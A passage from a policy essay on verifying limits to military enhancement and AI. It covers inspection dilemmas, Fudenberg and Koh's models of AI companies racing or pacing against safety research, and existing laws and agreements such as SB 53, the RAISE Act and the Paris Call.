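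Rivals that want to limit enhancement by agreement need some way to catch cheating. The main difficulty, which the arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described in 2020, is that inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see things that would help their own side in a war. If every inspection is either too weak to catch cheats or too revealing to be safe, the two sides go on arming, even though both would prefer a limit.

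Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side. A side that cheats gains another 6 if nobody notices but loses the 10 if inspectors find out. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating is worthwhile when 6(1 − *q*) is greater than 10*q*, so inspectors need at least a 37.5 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. Inspecting missile silos this thoroughly might reveal secrets worth 2, which leaves each side 8 better off. Inspectors checking an AI adviser might have to see its data and the questions analysts ask it. If those secrets are worth 12, each side is better off without an agreement.

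Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, explain why arms control is so hard for AI. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and it is used in so much of the economy and the armed forces that inspectors checking on it would learn about everything else too. Nuclear energy is different because it has its own facilities, and inspectors visiting a power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of similar uses and wide integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Volpe has argued elsewhere that biotechnology is in it as well. A laboratory developing a drug for night-shift nurses would look much like one developing the same drug for pilots.

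One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. Rocketry offers a rough precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still launched from the surface. Governments made these choices for other reasons, but the changes made missiles and space rockets easier to tell apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets.

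The idea would work better for some enhancements than for others. Armies could agree to add a harmless marker to their stimulants that shows up in a blood test, but a cheat would leave it out. Inspectors would then have to look for unknown drugs, as sports authorities tried to do with East Germany, with poor results. A ban on implants in healthy soldiers would be easier to check. Inspectors could scan the heads of randomly chosen soldiers, which would show any electrodes without revealing their software. They would have nothing comparable to scan when checking for an AI adviser.

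### Can rivals slow down without inspectors?

In two models from 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine whether two rival companies could restrain themselves just by watching each other. They think the results may also apply to the United States and China. In both models, a company's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's, and a disaster would end the profits of both.

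*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that must each decide when to stop racing for good. Each company notices that its rival has stopped only after a delay. In one example of an extremely dangerous race, with time measured in years, disaster strikes after one year on average. When each company knows that the other is rational, both are certain to stop eventually as long as the average delay in noticing is less than 15 years.

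The numbers are very different when trust is low. Suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and expects an irrational rival never to stop. If news takes more than about 28 months on average, there are two equilibria: both companies stop immediately, or both race for ever. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, the only equilibrium is for both to race for ever, because each waits for the other to stop first. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

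The second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is about slowing AI development rather than stopping it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing down so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. In the model, safety research advances at a constant speed, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading company is ahead of safety research. Companies can slow down, pause and restart at any time. They are pacing when both stay exactly level with safety research, and there is then no risk of disaster.

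Each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. A company can cheat by secretly racing during that delay. Its rival will eventually notice and start racing too, but by then the cheater has a lead that it will keep, and a longer delay makes that lead bigger. The cheater is also exposed to the danger it creates, so the companies can still pace themselves despite a long delay if that danger is great enough.

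Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a company that races. Suppose also that racing raises a company's own profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 per cent, and that both companies discount future profits at 30 per cent. The table, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, shows how long the delay can be before pacing breaks down.

| Yearly rate of disaster while ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
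|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 13% | About 3 months |
| 15% | About 14 months |
| 20% | About 4½ years |
| 25% or more | Pacing can last at any delay |

Between 12.5 and 25 per cent, whether restraint is possible depends on transparency. Even when restraint is possible, it isn't guaranteed, because with any delay there is also an equilibrium in which both companies race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal work. Real companies don't know the rate of disaster or exactly how far safety research has got, so they could easily disagree about whether they were pacing.

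Both models give little reason to expect restraint in ordinary enhancement. In them, rivals hold back because they fear a shared disaster, and a faster analyst or a more alert pilot creates almost no such danger. Most enhancement therefore belongs in the first row of the table, where better monitoring does not help. Rivals might still hold back for other reasons, such as the expense or the harm to their own soldiers.

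### What existing rules reach

The newest AI laws apply to companies, not to armies or intelligence agencies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A foreign government could learn something from these documents about the models American companies build, but very little about an agency that uses one of them and nothing about implants or drugs.

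Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Even if they had, a secret adviser that worked as intended would cause no incident to report.

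Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules. An implant that lets a soldier fire a weapon would probably need a review, but lawyers could dispute whether a stimulant or a planning tool is a means of warfare. Each state carries out its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them, so they may protect civilians and soldiers without giving a rival any information.

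UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers issues such as consent and the privacy of brain data, which are as important for soldiers as for patients. But it isn't binding, and UNESCO has no inspectors to check whether military hospitals follow it.

The rules give enhanced soldiers little protection beyond what their own armed forces provide. Favaro and Schwarz point out that conscription makes the problem of consent worse, and ask whether soldiers could have an enhancement reversed when they leave. Requiring armed forces to register trials with an independent medical body, which could keep the results confidential, would address some of these problems without giving rivals the details. No such international requirement exists. The rules also don't require a government to tell other states that it has given its analysts a secret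 AI adviser or its pilots a new drug.
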